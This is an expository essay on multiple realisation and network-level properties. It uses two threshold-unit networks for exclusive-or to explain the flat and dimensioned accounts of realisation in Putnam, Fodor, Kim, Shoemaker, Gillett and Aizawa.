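# Multiple realisation and how the properties of networks depend on their components

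## How a network can have a property that its parts lack

A property is multiply realised when different things have it in relevantly different ways. Memory is a common example. Human memory depends on the hippocampus and bee memory on the mushroom bodies, which are very different structures. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this as a plausible case of one cognitive kind with two sorts of physical basis. Philosophers took up the idea of multiple realisation in the 1960s to argue that mental states are not brain states. They have since applied it to economics, biochemistry and physics, and they still disagree about how often it occurs and what it implies.

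Many cases of multiple realisation involve networks, such as neurons joined by synapses or genes that switch one another on and off. A network can do things that none of its parts can do alone, and two networks with different parts can do the same thing. Biological networks are complicated, so it helps to begin with an artificial one that a reader can check by hand.

### An illustration: two networks for exclusive-or

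Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. A threshold unit is about the simplest device that might compute it. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, calls such a unit a rough analogue of a neuron.

A single unit with both weights at 1 computes OR if its threshold is 1 and AND if its threshold is 2. With suitable weights and thresholds, single units can compute fourteen of the sixteen functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. The two they cannot compute are exclusive-or and its complement.

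The proof, which Rojas (1996), in *Neural Networks*, sets out, takes four lines. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. To compute exclusive-or, the unit would have to meet all of these conditions:

- inputs 0, 0 give output 0, so 0 < θ
- inputs 1, 0 give output 1, so w₁ ≥ θ
- inputs 0, 1 give output 1, so w₂ ≥ θ
- inputs 1, 1 give output 0, so w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, so w₁ + w₂ must exceed θ, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights and threshold can therefore satisfy all the conditions. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of university lecture notes, shows this geometrically, with the four possible inputs at the corners of a square. A threshold unit divides the plane with a straight line and outputs 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The inputs that should give 1 sit at opposite corners,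 as do the inputs that should give 0. Because the two diagonals cross, no straight line can separate the two pairs.

Three units are enough to compute exclusive or (XOR) if two of them, the hidden units, feed the third. In network A, one hidden unit computes OR and the other computes AND, and the output unit fires when OR minus AND is at least 1. In network B, one hidden unit computes "first but not second", with a weight of 1 on the first input, −1 on the second and a threshold of 1. The other computes "second but not first", with the weights swapped. The output unit fires when the sum of the two is at least 1.

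| Inputs | A: OR, AND | A: OR − AND | A: output | B: first only, second only | B: sum | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B give the same output in every row, but their hidden units do not always match. An observer who could see only A's hidden units could tell how many inputs were on, but not which one if only one was on. An observer who could see only B's hidden units could tell which input was on if only one was, but could not tell whether none or both were on.

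The proof concerns threshold units, and real neurons may be more capable. In *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, Li, Sun and Zang (2026) simulated human cortical neurons with two groups of synapses on their dendrites, the branches that receive input. Moderate drive through either group alone made the model cell fire, but drive through both at once held the dendrite at a high voltage that blocked firing. This is the exclusive-or pattern, though it broke down when all the synapses acted at the same instant. A threshold unit cannot behave like this, because its output never falls as its summed input rises. So the parts of some networks may be able to compute exclusive-or, even though the parts of networks A and B cannot.

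### The terms

Each unit in the example is a component, meaning a part of a network that interacts with other parts. Computing exclusive-or is a network-level property, meaning a property of the whole network, and no component in this example has it.

Many things can share a property, while a property instance is one thing having that property at a particular time. If an engineer builds networks A and B, which both compute exclusive-or, and runs them side by side, there are two instances of one property, computing exclusive-or. The distinction matters because some accounts of realisation relate properties and others relate instances, and arguments about whether two things "have the same property" can go wrong if nobody says which they mean.

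A causal power is what a property enables its bearer to do or undergo in given circumstances. The weights and threshold of the AND unit in network A enable it to keep the output unit off when both inputs are on. Computing exclusive-or enables the whole network to run a staircase light that can be switched on or off from either end.

Realisation is the non-causal relation by which something has one property because of other properties, its own or its parts'. It is non-causal because the network already computes exclusive-or once its weights, thresholds and connections are in place, rather than producing it later as an effect. Whatever does the realising is called the realiser. Baysan's *Emergence, Function, and Realization* traces the notion's arrival in the philosophy of mind to functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the job it does. On the definition of realisation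 that suits this view, a property P realises a property F when a causal role defines F and P plays that role. There are rival definitions, and the dispute among them is a large part of the subject.

People often call properties like these emergent, but the word covers two different ideas. In Baysan's terms, a realised property is nothing over and above its realisers, while a strongly emergent property is something further, which the physical facts and the laws of physics do not guarantee. Exclusive-or in networks A and B is not strongly emergent, because anyone who knows the weights, thresholds and connections can work out its whole truth table.

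Multiple realisation also differs from multiple realisability. If the engineer has built both networks, and they differ in a relevant way, then exclusive-or is multiply realised. If B exists only as a drawing, exclusive-or is still multiply realisable. Showing that a property is multiply realised requires actual cases, whereas a coherent possibility may be enough to show that it is multiply realisable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, metaphysicians have mostly argued about what is possible, and philosophers who work closely with the cognitive and brain sciences have mostly argued about actual cases.

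### Putnam's argument about minds and brains

This would have attracted little attention without Hilary Putnam's 1967 argument against the identity theory, which held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as water is H₂O.

Putnam says in *The Nature of Mental States* (the later title of the 1967 paper) that an identity theorist would have to find a physical-chemical state that an organism is in if and only if it is in pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be capable of this state, and any physically possible creature that cannot feel pain would have to be incapable of it. The theorist would also need to be sure that any extraterrestrial creature capable of pain could be in the same state. The theory covers every psychological state, so it is false if even one, such as hunger, has different physical correlates in an octopus and a mammal. Putnam thought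 it "overwhelmingly probable" that some such case exists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument in what has become its standard form:

1. At least some mental kinds are multiply realisable by distinct physical kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realise a mental kind, that mental kind is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

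The argument is valid, and the networks show why the second premise is attractive. Computing exclusive-or cannot be the same property as having an OR unit and an AND unit wired as in network A, because network B computes exclusive-or without having those units wired that way.

The first premise is less secure. Putnam presented it as an empirical bet and gave no data on octopus hunger. He also conceded that evolution sometimes produces the same structure twice, as with the eyes of octopuses and mammals, and might conceivably have done so with pain. An identity theorist could respond by defining a new physical state as "the octopus state or the mammal state", but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc without much argument.

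David Lewis replied in 1969 that identity claims are tacitly restricted. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" are compatible if the first is about this week and the second is about last week. In the same way, pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Jaegwon Kim later developed a similar idea, in which mental states are reduced separately for each type of physical structure. This seems a good way to keep some identities, but it gives up the one Putnam attacked, between pain and a single physical state shared by all creatures in pain.

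Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He modelled organisms as probabilistic automata, each described by a table that gives the probability of each next state and each motor output for every combination of internal state and sensory input. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of, so creatures with very different brains can satisfy the same one. Putnam added that similar behaviour in two animals is some reason to expect a similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to expect similar physical details.

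### Fodor's extension to the special sciences

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, took the argument well beyond psychology. The special sciences are the sciences other than basic physics, and Fodor's target was the doctrine that all of them reduce to it. He gave "reduce" a precise sense. Suppose a special science has a law on which situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂:

S₁x → S₂x

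To reduce this law, one needs a physical law, P₁x → P₂x, and a pair of bridge laws to connect the two vocabularies:

S₁x ⇄ P₁x and S₂x ⇄ P₂x

Every kind in the laws of economics, for example, must then match a kind in the laws of physics, and the match must itself hold as a law.

Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economic generalisation that bad money drives out good. It concerns monetary exchanges. Some of these involve strings of wampum, some involve dollar bills, and in others a person signs a cheque. Fodor was happy to grant that each exchange is a physical event. But a physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of the form "this or that or the other". A bridge law would also have to cover every monetary exchange there could be, including those in currencies that nobody has invented. Set out as premises and conclusion, the argument runs roughly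 as follows:

1. A special science reduces to physics only if each kind in its laws lines up, by law, with a kind in the laws of physics.
2. The events that belong to some special-science kinds are so varied physically that only a disjunction of physical descriptions covers them.
3. A disjunction of that sort is not a physical kind.
4. So the sciences that use such kinds do not reduce to physics.

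The conclusion is compatible with what Fodor called token physicalism, the claim that every event the sciences talk about is a physical event. He suspected that many people accepted reduction only because they confused it with this weaker claim.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about disjunctions. Fodor defended it by observing that it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat, but it does not seem to be a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. The example is persuasive, though it depends on a view about which predicates belong in laws, and Fodor admitted that he could define "law" and "natural kind" only in terms of each other. He did not consider his reasons conclusive.

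Robert Richardson objected in 1979 to the first premise. Ernest Nagel's account of reduction, which Fodor had in mind, required only that the physical condition be sufficient for the higher-level one, and other conditions can be sufficient too. "Anything wired like network A computes exclusive-or" is therefore a good bridge from components to network, however network B is wired. The objection weakens the case against reduction but does not affect Putnam's case against identity.

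Fodor thought the point of reduction was to explain the physical mechanisms by which events come to conform to the laws of the special sciences, not to match up kinds. Those mechanisms may differ from one realiser to the next. If some realiser of S₁ has no lawful connection to any realiser of S₂, the higher-level law linking S₁ to S₂ has an exception, which the lower-level science can explain.

### What is in dispute

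Both arguments rest on the assumption that everyone understands the relation of realisation well enough. Later writers have questioned this on three points, all of which arise in networks A and B.

The flat and dimensioned views disagree about which properties realisation can relate. Exclusive-or is a property of the network, while the weights and thresholds are properties of its units. On the flat view, a realised property and its realiser must belong to the same individual, so only a property of the whole network can realise exclusive-or, such as its having units of certain kinds in a certain arrangement. On the dimensioned view, the properties of the units can together realise a different property of the whole.

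Philosophers also disagree about when two realisers are different. If the weights and threshold of the OR unit are multiplied by ten, it still computes OR, although it is physically a different unit. Bland sorted networks of this shape by the function each unit computes. Each of the three units can compute any of fourteen functions, which gives 2,744 combinations, and 16 of them compute exclusive-or. These 16 form eight mirror-image pairs, with the left and right hidden units exchanged. This architecture therefore realises exclusive-or in infinitely many ways, sixteen, eight or perhaps fewer, depending on which differences count. The design of A and B is known, but when a network has learned exclusive-or from examples, it may not be clear which design is present. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists 56 logical formulas equivalent to exclusive-or and describes a small trained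 network that more than one interpretation fits.

The remaining dispute is over causal equivalence, or whether realisers must be alike in their causal powers. Fodor required the physical events that realise a psychological kind to share only the properties that make them members of that kind. Networks A and B meet that standard, because they give the same output for every input. But they do not share all their causal powers, since their hidden units respond differently to the same inputs, and losing a hidden unit would cause different errors in each. Kim held that each instance of a realised property has exactly the causal powers of its realiser. If he was right, computing exclusive-or gives A one set of powers and B another, and anyone who explains something by saying that both networks compute exclusive-or has to show that this is still a single property.

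## The flat view: one thing has both properties

The flat view follows fairly directly from what philosophers first used realisation to explain. Physics has no terms for pains, purchases or the states of a computer program, so anyone who thinks that everything is physical must explain how such things can exist. In *Understanding the Dimensions of Realization*, Polger and Shapiro describe the answer they take from Putnam, Lewis and Fodor, which is that whether something belongs to one of these kinds depends on what it can do, whatever it is made of. Physical objects can do these things, so the explanation doesn't require a separate mental or economic substance.

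Functionalists pick out a realiser by the role it plays. Suppose a woman is in pain because some state of her nervous system plays the pain role in her. Then she has both the property of being in pain and the property of having a nervous system in that state, as the flat view requires.

Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, illustrated the idea with genes. To be a gene, on this treatment, is to have some property that does a certain causal job, namely passing on characteristics from parents to offspring. DNA turned out to do the job. In general form:

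Having E = having some property P such that C₁, …, Cₙ cause P to occur, and P causes F₁, …, Fₘ to occur.

Any P that fits the description realises E, and more than one may fit. Kim described three steps for explaining E in this way: defining E by its causal role, finding what plays that role, and supplying a lower-level theory of how it does so. For the gene, the second step took many years of research.

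The role of an object's state depends on the system the object is in, so the same state can play different roles. Gozzano (2008), in *Levels, orders and the causal status of mental properties*, describes a metal disk that turns on a hinge inside a ring. Closing the disk stops an engine if the device is the engine's throttle valve, but completes a circuit if the device is wired into one. The closed position therefore realises "off" in the engine and "on" in the circuit, which nobody could discover by examining the disk alone.

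### Kim's second-order properties

In Kim's terminology, E is a second-order property. *Second Order Properties* (Gozzano 2003) quotes the definition from Kim's 1998 book *Mind in a Physical World*: F is a second-order property over a set B of base properties if and only if F is the property of having some property P in B that meets a condition D. Having a primary colour is an example. A tile has it by being red, blue or green, the colours that meet the condition of yielding the whole visible spectrum when mixed.

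The name is a little misleading, but *Kim's Functionalism* helps by distinguishing second-order from second-level properties. Being a primary colour is second-level because it is a property of red, which is itself a property. Having a primary colour is second-order, and it is a property of the tile, which is also the thing that is red. Kim generalised this, holding that a second-order property and its realisers "are properties of the very same objects".

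Kim therefore distinguished orders from levels. Levels concern objects and their parts, such as a person, a cell and a molecule. "Has a primary colour" and "is red" are properties of different orders, but both belong to the tile rather than its molecules.

A tile that has a primary colour by being red has the causal powers of red things, and red gains no further powers by counting as primary. Kim concluded that a second-order property, such as having a primary colour, adds no causal powers, and he doubted that it was a genuine property. If we say that someone murdered Jones, and the murderer is one of several suspects, "someone" is not an extra suspect. Kim thought that, in the same way, saying that a thing has some property that meets a condition does not create a new property.

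Kim then argued that if M is the property of having a property that fits a certain role, and P is the property that fits it, then M is the property of having P, which is just P. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, objected to this argument. "The colour of the sky" picks out blue, but "having the colour of the sky" plausibly means matching the sky, whatever colour it is. If the sky were green, grass would match it. The objection looks right. Block suggests that Kim needed the more modest claim that a word such as "pain" can pick out whatever first-order property plays the role in a given case. But if only this modest claim holds, networks A and B may share only the description "computes exclusive-or", and no property that corresponds to it.

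### Shoemaker's subset account

Sydney Shoemaker wanted realised properties to do some causal work. According to Baysan's *Realization Relations in Metaphysics* (2015), he objected that a functional definition stipulates that the realiser plays the role, so the realiser pre-empts the property it realises. On Shoemaker's 2001 account, property X realises property Y if and only if the conditional powers that Y bestows are a subset of those that X bestows. A conditional power is one that a property gives its bearer provided the bearer has certain other properties. For instance, network A's wiring enables it to work a lamp only if the network also has a power supply.

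Colours again make a convenient example. Imagine three sensors, one that responds to any shade of red, one that responds only to scarlet and one that responds only to crimson. If we pretend that the colours have no other powers, the lists are short:

| Power | Red | Scarlet | Crimson |
|---|---|---|---|
| To set off the any-red sensor | yes | yes | yes |
| To set off the scarlet sensor | no | yes | no |
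| To set off the crimson sensor | no | no | yes |

On Shoemaker's account, red has one power, and scarlet has that power and another, so scarlet realises red. Crimson realises red too. When a scarlet tile sets off the any-red sensor, it uses a power that belongs to both red and scarlet, so one property's being a cause does not rule out the other's being a cause too. Red has the same single power in every red tile, whatever the tile's shade. For Kim, by contrast, red in a scarlet tile would have both of scarlet's powers.

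Some defenders of the account, Shoemaker among them, explain the lack of competition by treating an instance of the realised property as something like a part of an instance of its realiser. Baysan describes Paul Audi's objection that wholes depend on their parts, so if red is part of scarlet, scarlet should depend on red. By the same reasoning, physical properties would depend on mental ones, and a physicalist wants the reverse. Baysan proposes to treat the talk of parts as an analogy. Jessica Wilson's version of the account does not use the idea of parts. Each power of the realised property is identical to one of the realiser's powers, but the realised property still has a distinctive set of powers, because its set is smaller.

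The bare definition also seems to count too many properties as realisers. Being red and square has all the powers of being red and some more, so it should realise being red. But no one would explain why a tile is red by saying that it is red and square. Baysan's requirement that a realiser explain what it realises would exclude this case, though the subset relation alone does not supply that explanation.

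Andrew Melnyk and Kim both noticed a further problem with the subset account. Even if X's powers include all of Y's, it does not follow that whatever has X also has Y. Perhaps a thing could have all the powers of red things and yet not be red. This problem disappears if a property is nothing more than a set of powers, which is close to a theory that Shoemaker had defended since 1980. The subset account is therefore considerably more secure for someone who already accepts that theory.

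### Polger and Shapiro's physical realisers

Polger and Shapiro agree that realising a property means playing its role, but they deny that a property could be the realiser, because playing a role involves doing things and properties, unlike brains, don't do anything. A realiser of pain is a concrete physical thing that has the features distinctive of pain. They add that "C realises pain" does not mean that pain is made of C, since asking what a property is made of is like asking what a number is made of. On their account, the realiser of exclusive-or is the network A that the engineer has built and switched on, and a network B that exists only as a drawing realises nothing.

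It is unclear how far this differs from the other two versions. Polger and Shapiro accept that a brain's properties help to explain what it can do, and that the realised property and the physical property that goes with it must belong to the same individual. Shoemaker took talk of one property realising another as shorthand for a claim about their instances. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about how to phrase a shared idea. Polger and Shapiro also admit that they still need to explain what roles are and what it takes to play one. This is a substantial gap, because their account of realisation consists almost entirely of role-playing.

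### What realises a property of a network

Since the flat view allows only a property of the whole network to realise exclusive-or, its defenders need to say what such a property is like. Kim's notion of a micro-based property gives a precise answer. A thing has a micro-based property when it divides completely into non-overlapping parts a₁, …, aₙ such that P₁(a₁), …, Pₙ(aₙ) and R(a₁, …, aₙ), where each P is a property of a part and R is a relation among the parts. A water molecule's having two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, bonded in a certain way, is one example. For network A:

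- a₁ has weights 1 and 1 and threshold 1, so it computes OR
- a₂ has weights 1 and 1 and threshold 2, so it computes AND
- a₃ has weights 1 and −1 and threshold 1
- R is the wiring, which takes both inputs to a₁ and a₂, and their outputs to a₃

Having units like these, connected in this way, is also called a structural property. It belongs to the network, since none of the units contains three such units. Computing exclusive-or is then the second-order property of having some property that makes the output 1 if and only if exactly one input is 1. A's structural property meets that condition, so A has both the structural property and the second-order one.

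Kim argued that a structural property has powers of its own and is not just the components' properties under another name. His example was a table with a mass of ten kilograms. As Endicott explains in *Flat Versus Dimensioned*, the table's mass gives it powers that differ from those of its constituents, each of which has a much smaller mass. The table can push the pointer of a scale to ten, though none of its molecules can. Network A's structure likewise enables it to run a staircase light from two switches, which no single threshold unit can do.

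A's structure also gives it powers that have nothing to do with exclusive-or. If the AND unit fails and stays at 0, A computes OR instead. If either hidden unit in B fails in the same way, B stops responding to one of the inputs when only that input is on. On Shoemaker's account, these powers belong to the structural properties of A and B, while the property of computing exclusive-or has only powers that the two structures share.

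Kim used the example of the table to answer a serious objection. If a realiser replaces what it realises as the cause, then neurons might replace minds as causes, molecules might replace neurons, and so on down, until only the particles of basic physics caused anything. Kim replied that a second-order property and its realiser belong to the same object, so no causal powers pass from the table to its molecules. Block objected that Socrates has psychological, neural, biochemical and atomic properties, and causal powers could drain from each to the next without leaving Socrates.

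Kim also answered that a micro-based property is identical to the arrangement of parts it supervenes on, so the two cannot compete as causes. But Block asked why one property could not have two such decompositions. An oak table and a steel one can both have a mass of ten kilograms, and having that mass cannot be identical to two different arrangements of parts. Kim usually dealt with such cases by splitting the higher-level property in two, but that seems hard to accept for mass.

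On the flat view, how the units give a network its structural property is a question about composition. Shoemaker did not call this realisation because a realiser should be sufficient for what it realises, and no property of a single part is sufficient for a property of the whole. Stimulated nerve fibres in a Petri dish, for instance, do not put anyone in pain, so Shoemaker's "total realiser" of pain includes the organism around the fibres. Endicott objects that the properties of all the parts together may well be sufficient. If so, Shoemaker's argument rules out the AND unit's threshold as a realiser of exclusive-or, but not the properties of all three units together with their wiring.

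Gozzano argues that the flat view must eventually address composition. A man has the property of having firing C-fibres (nerve fibres that philosophers traditionally associate with pain) only because his C-fibres are firing. Unless the properties of parts determine those of the whole, nobody could explain why this property of the man plays the pain role. Kim's third step, the lower-level theory, requires this explanation.

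### Gillett's charge and the reply

The strongest complaint from the philosophy of science comes from Carl Gillett. His *Moving beyond the subset model of Realization* (2010) argues that the subset model, his label for flat accounts generally, misdescribes how properties "make up" other properties in mechanistic explanations, which explain what something does by the workings of its parts. In the examples Gillett surveys, the properties of the parts are usually different in kind from those of the whole. Endicott recounts one from neuroscience, in which an ion channel in a neuron opens because its protein sub-units swivel when the charge around them changes. The sub-units' powers to swivel do not include the channel's power to let ions through, so the channel's powers are not a subset of the sub-units' powers.

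A defender of the flat view can answer that the right realiser is the channel's structural property, which does have the required powers. But neuroscientists explain the channel's opening without mentioning this property, and Gillett thinks that adding it "looks almost perversely profligate". Endicott replies that structural properties are useful for connecting sciences. Electrical engineers also study voltage-sensitive gates, and anyone who compares their gates with those in a neuron has to say what corresponds to a gate in the neuron, which is the whole channel with its structure. This is a good reason to describe the arrangement as a whole, but perhaps a weaker reason to count it as a further property.

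Polger and Shapiro had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2008 by denying that it identified a fault. They argued that philosophers introduced realisation to show how functional properties can exist in a physical world, not to explain how composite objects get the properties that enable them to play roles. Shoemaker had agreed in 2007 that the account needs a place for parts, but thought it a mistake to call the parts' properties realisers of the whole's properties. Polger and Shapiro's reply protects the flat view from Gillett's counterexamples by narrowing its scope. A neuroscientist can use the flat view to identify which property to explain when a group of neurons produces a rhythm that none of them produces alone, but will need some other relation to explain how the group produces it.

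## The dimensioned view: properties of parts realise a property of the whole

Carl Gillett proposed that this other relation, between the properties of parts and a property of the whole, is also realisation. He set out this account in papers published in 2002 and 2003, calling it "dimensioned" in contrast to "flat" accounts. Ken Aizawa has since developed it with him, mostly through examples from chemistry and neuroscience.

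Gillett's opening example in 2002 was the hardness of a diamond. Each carbon atom in a diamond sits at the centre of a tetrahedron of four others, and the covalent bonds in these tetrahedra account for the extreme hardness, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Diamond Crystal Structure*. Hardness also depends on how the atoms are arranged. Graphite is also carbon, but according to a University of Bristol page on diamond, its atoms form flat layers that can slip past each other because the bonds between them are weak.

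Gillett took flat accounts to require that the realised property and its realiser belong to the same individual, and that the realiser itself contribute the causal powers distinctive of the realised property. The carbon atoms' properties meet neither condition. The hardness belongs to the diamond, while the bonding and alignment belong to its atoms, and no carbon atom can scratch glass as a diamond can. A flat theorist must therefore deny that the bonding and alignment of the atoms realise the hardness, and Gillett thought this excluded a "vast swathe" of similar cases in the sciences.

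The flat theorist can answer, as with the ion channel, that the diamond has a structural property that realises its hardness. Gillett anticipated this answer and called the structural property COMBO. In *Developing the Explanatory Dimensions of Part-Whole Realization*, Endicott reports the reply that one must still break COMBO down into the properties of the atoms. That seems right, and Gozzano makes much the same point about C-fibres.

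### The definition, clause by clause

Gillett's 2002 definition says what it takes for some things, F₁ to Fₙ, to realise an instance of a property G in an individual s:

- F₁ to Fₙ are instances of properties or relations. In the diamond they are the atoms' bonds and their alignment.
- The individual s has the powers that make G the property it is, which Gillett calls its "individuative" powers. For hardness, these include the power to scratch softer things.
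- It has those powers in virtue of powers that F₁ to Fₙ contribute, either to s or to its constituents.
- The dependence does not also run the other way.

The second clause relies on a causal theory of properties, as Shoemaker's account does. In *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, Aizawa and Gillett adopt a fairly weak version, on which all instances of a property in the actual world contribute the same powers under the same conditions. They need not claim that a property is nothing more than a set of powers.

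The words "to s or to its constituents" allow flat cases. Endicott reads Gillett as wanting one definition to cover both flat and dimensioned cases, and points out that the original wording also allows a single property instance to be the realiser. Gillett's 2007 version instead requires several instances.

The later schema in Aizawa and Gillett (2011), *The autonomy of psychology in the age of neuroscience*, adds that F₁ to Fₙ must contribute their powers together and under background conditions, abbreviated as $. The most familiar conditions are temperature and pressure. Aizawa (2022), in *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited*, gives the example of a light-sensitive protein in the eye. Above a certain temperature the protein changes shape and responds to different frequencies of light, so the properties of its parts no longer realise the same property of the whole.

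### A molecule with two atoms

Aizawa illustrates the schema with hydrogen fluoride, whose molecules each consist of one hydrogen atom and one fluorine atom. Such a molecule has a dipole moment, which means that its charge is lopsided, with the fluorine end more negative than the hydrogen end. Chemists explain this by electronegativity, a measure of how strongly an atom draws the electrons in a bond towards itself. Hydrogen has an electronegativity of 2.2 on the Pauling scale and fluorine has one of about 4, so the shared electrons cluster nearer the fluorine. In terms of the schema:

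- s is the molecule, and G is its dipole moment
- F₁ is the hydrogen atom's electronegativity, F₂ is the fluorine atom's, and F₃ is the bond between them
- $ includes a temperature at which the molecule holds together
- F₁ and F₂ give each atom the power to pull on the shared electrons, and F₃ sets the two pulls against each other
- as a result, the molecule has the powers of a dipole, such as the power to turn until it lines up with an electric field
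- the atoms do not owe their electronegativities to the dipole moment

Some commentators have objected that nobody needs such an elaborate schema to understand such simple chemistry. Aizawa replies that the chemical example is meant to explain the schema, and expects examples from psychology to be much more complicated because they will involve many more properties.

Even in a molecule as simple as water, several property instances together realise one, the molecule's polarity. The realisers are the two hydrogen atoms' electronegativities, the oxygen atom's electronegativity of 3.44 and the angle of about 105° between the bonds. The angle is a relation among the atoms, and it matters as much as the electronegativities. If the atoms lay in a straight line with the oxygen in the middle, the effects of the two bonds would cancel out and the molecule would not be polar.

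In a blog post, *Understanding Compositional Explanations in the Sciences*, Gillett concludes from this that a realised property instance is not identical to its realisers, even if nothing else ever realises that property, because many things cannot be identical to one thing. Putnam and Fodor relied on examples of multiple realisation, such as octopuses and wampum, to argue against identity, but Gillett's argument can be made with a single molecule. It rules out less than theirs does, however. It shows that the dipole moment is not identical to the separate properties of the atoms, but leaves open whether it is identical to the whole arrangement, as Kim would have said it is.

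The relation is also asymmetric. A chemist might infer something about the atoms from the molecule's dipole moment, but the atoms do not have their electronegativities because of it. Causation is usually asymmetric too, but Aizawa and Gillett give several reasons for thinking that realisation is not causation. Causation takes time, holds between wholly distinct things and usually involves a transfer of energy or a force. The atoms' properties determine the molecule's dipole moment at once, the molecule is not wholly distinct from its atoms, and no energy passes from them to it.

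Gillett mainly stresses that the powers of the parts differ in kind from those of the whole. He argues that a flat account would turn explanations like that of the diamond's hardness into what Daniel Dennett called homuncular explanations, which explain why one thing has a power by citing another thing with the same power. (The name comes from explaining sight by supposing that a little person inside the head looks at the images.) Polger and Shapiro say that flat theorists do not use realisation to explain how wholes get their powers, though the objection would be serious if they did.

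The difference in kind also seems to be common but not universal. Gillett (2025), in *Reduction, Emergence and the Metaphysics in Science*, lists a muscle's energy among the properties realised by properties of parts. That energy is the combined energy of the muscle's cells, so the parts and the whole have the same kind of property in different amounts. The schema allows this because it does not specify how different the powers must be.

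### Network A in the schema

In network A, s is the network and G is the property of computing exclusive-or. The realisers are the two weights and the threshold of each unit, nine property instances in all, and the connections between the units, which are relations. The conditions $ include a power supply and inputs that stay steady long enough for every unit to respond. The power that makes G the property it is, or at least the main one, is the power to output 1 if and only if exactly one input is 1.

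A component's own powers can be very unlike those of the network. The AND unit, for example, fires only when the network must output 0. On the dimensioned view, the unit's threshold is still one of nine property instances that, together with the wiring, realise exclusive-or, whereas Shoemaker's account excludes the threshold as a realiser.

The asymmetry also holds for a network that learns exclusive-or from examples. At any given moment, its weights, thresholds and connections determine what it computes, and not the reverse. Its wrong answers do lead the training procedure to change its weights, but this is causation, in which earlier outputs affect later weights.

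The account so far relies heavily on "in virtue of", and Endicott objects that Gillett left the phrase undefined. In the 2007 version, Gillett replaced it with a relation between powers called comprising. Triggering a power results in a process, and the powers of some parts comprise a power of the whole when the parts' processes together implement the whole's process. For example, when both of network A's inputs are on, the OR and AND units fire and the output unit stays silent, and together these make up the network's response of 0. In this version, F₁ to Fₙ realise G if the powers they contribute together comprise the powers distinctive of G.

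Gillett also describes realisation less technically, as "joint role-filling". On Gillett's view, the parts together fill the role of the whole, though none of them plays that role alone, whereas on the flat view one thing plays the role that defines a property. The three units of network A jointly fill the role of an exclusive-or device in this way.

### Two sets of realisers at the same level

Aizawa and Gillett add a definition of multiple realisation. A property G is multiply realised if and only if:

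1. under conditions $, an individual s has an instance of G in virtue of powers that F₁ to Fₙ contribute to s or its constituents, and not vice versa
2. under conditions $\*, an individual s\* has an instance of G in virtue of powers that F\*₁ to F\*ₘ contribute to s\* or its constituents, and not vice versa
3. F₁ to Fₙ are not the same as F\*₁ to F\*ₘ
4. the two sets are at the same scientific level

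The conditions and the individual may be the same in both cases. The parts realise an instance of the property each time, but the property itself is multiply realised. Networks A and B meet the definition because both compute exclusive-or, while A's hidden units have different weights and thresholds from B's.

The definition would be nearly useless without the fourth clause. Neuroscientists might explain one person's pain by the properties of neurons and also by the properties of the molecules in those neurons, but nobody would say that the pain therefore has two realisations in the sense that interested Putnam.

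The trouble arises because Aizawa and Gillett treat realisation as transitive. If the properties of transistors realise the weights and thresholds of network A, and these help to realise exclusive-or, then the transistors' properties help to realise exclusive-or too. The two sets of properties differ, and the definition allows s and s\* to be the same network. Exclusive-or would therefore count as multiply realised under the first three clauses even if network A were the only network that computed it. The same would be true of almost any property of a thing whose parts have parts.

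The clause helps only if the notion of a level is reasonably clear. In notes to a 2013 paper on how parts make up wholes, Gillett suggests that entities are at the same level if they do or can take part together in the same causal mechanisms under the conditions in question. The units of network A send signals to one another, so they are at the same level, and the transistors inside them interact at a lower one.

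So whether a property is multiply realised depends on the level. Suppose the engineer makes two copies of network A, one from transistors and one from electromechanical relays, with the same weights, thresholds and connections. Exclusive-or then has one realisation at the level of units and two at the level of electrical parts. Aizawa and Gillett point out that, more generally, a property might be multiply realised by the properties of fundamental particles without being multiply realised by physiological properties. Anyone who reports multiple realisation should therefore say at which level it occurs.

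Aizawa's illustration is again molecular. Molecules of hydrogen (H₂), oxygen (O₂) and benzene (C₆H₆) all lack a dipole moment. In H₂, two atoms with an electronegativity of 2.2 pull equally on the electrons they share. In O₂ the pulls are equal too, but each atom has an electronegativity of 3.44. The explanation for benzene is different, because carbon and hydrogen have different electronegativities and the bonds between them are slightly polar. A dipole moment has a direction as well as a size, so a molecule's dipole moment is the vector sum of those of its bonds:

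μ = μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₙ

Benzene is a flat, symmetrical ring whose six carbon–hydrogen bonds point outwards at equal angles. Each bond's contribution cancels that of the bond opposite, so the sum is zero. H₂ and O₂ differ in the size of a property that their atoms have, while benzene's sum is zero because of how its atoms are arranged.

Lacking a dipole moment might not count as a property, particularly on a theory that identifies properties by the powers they contribute, although one could describe it as having a dipole moment of exactly zero. Aizawa and Gillett's other example, in which water and hydrogen fluoride are both polar, avoids this difficulty. But the two molecules have slightly different dipole moments, so they share only the less specific property of being polar.

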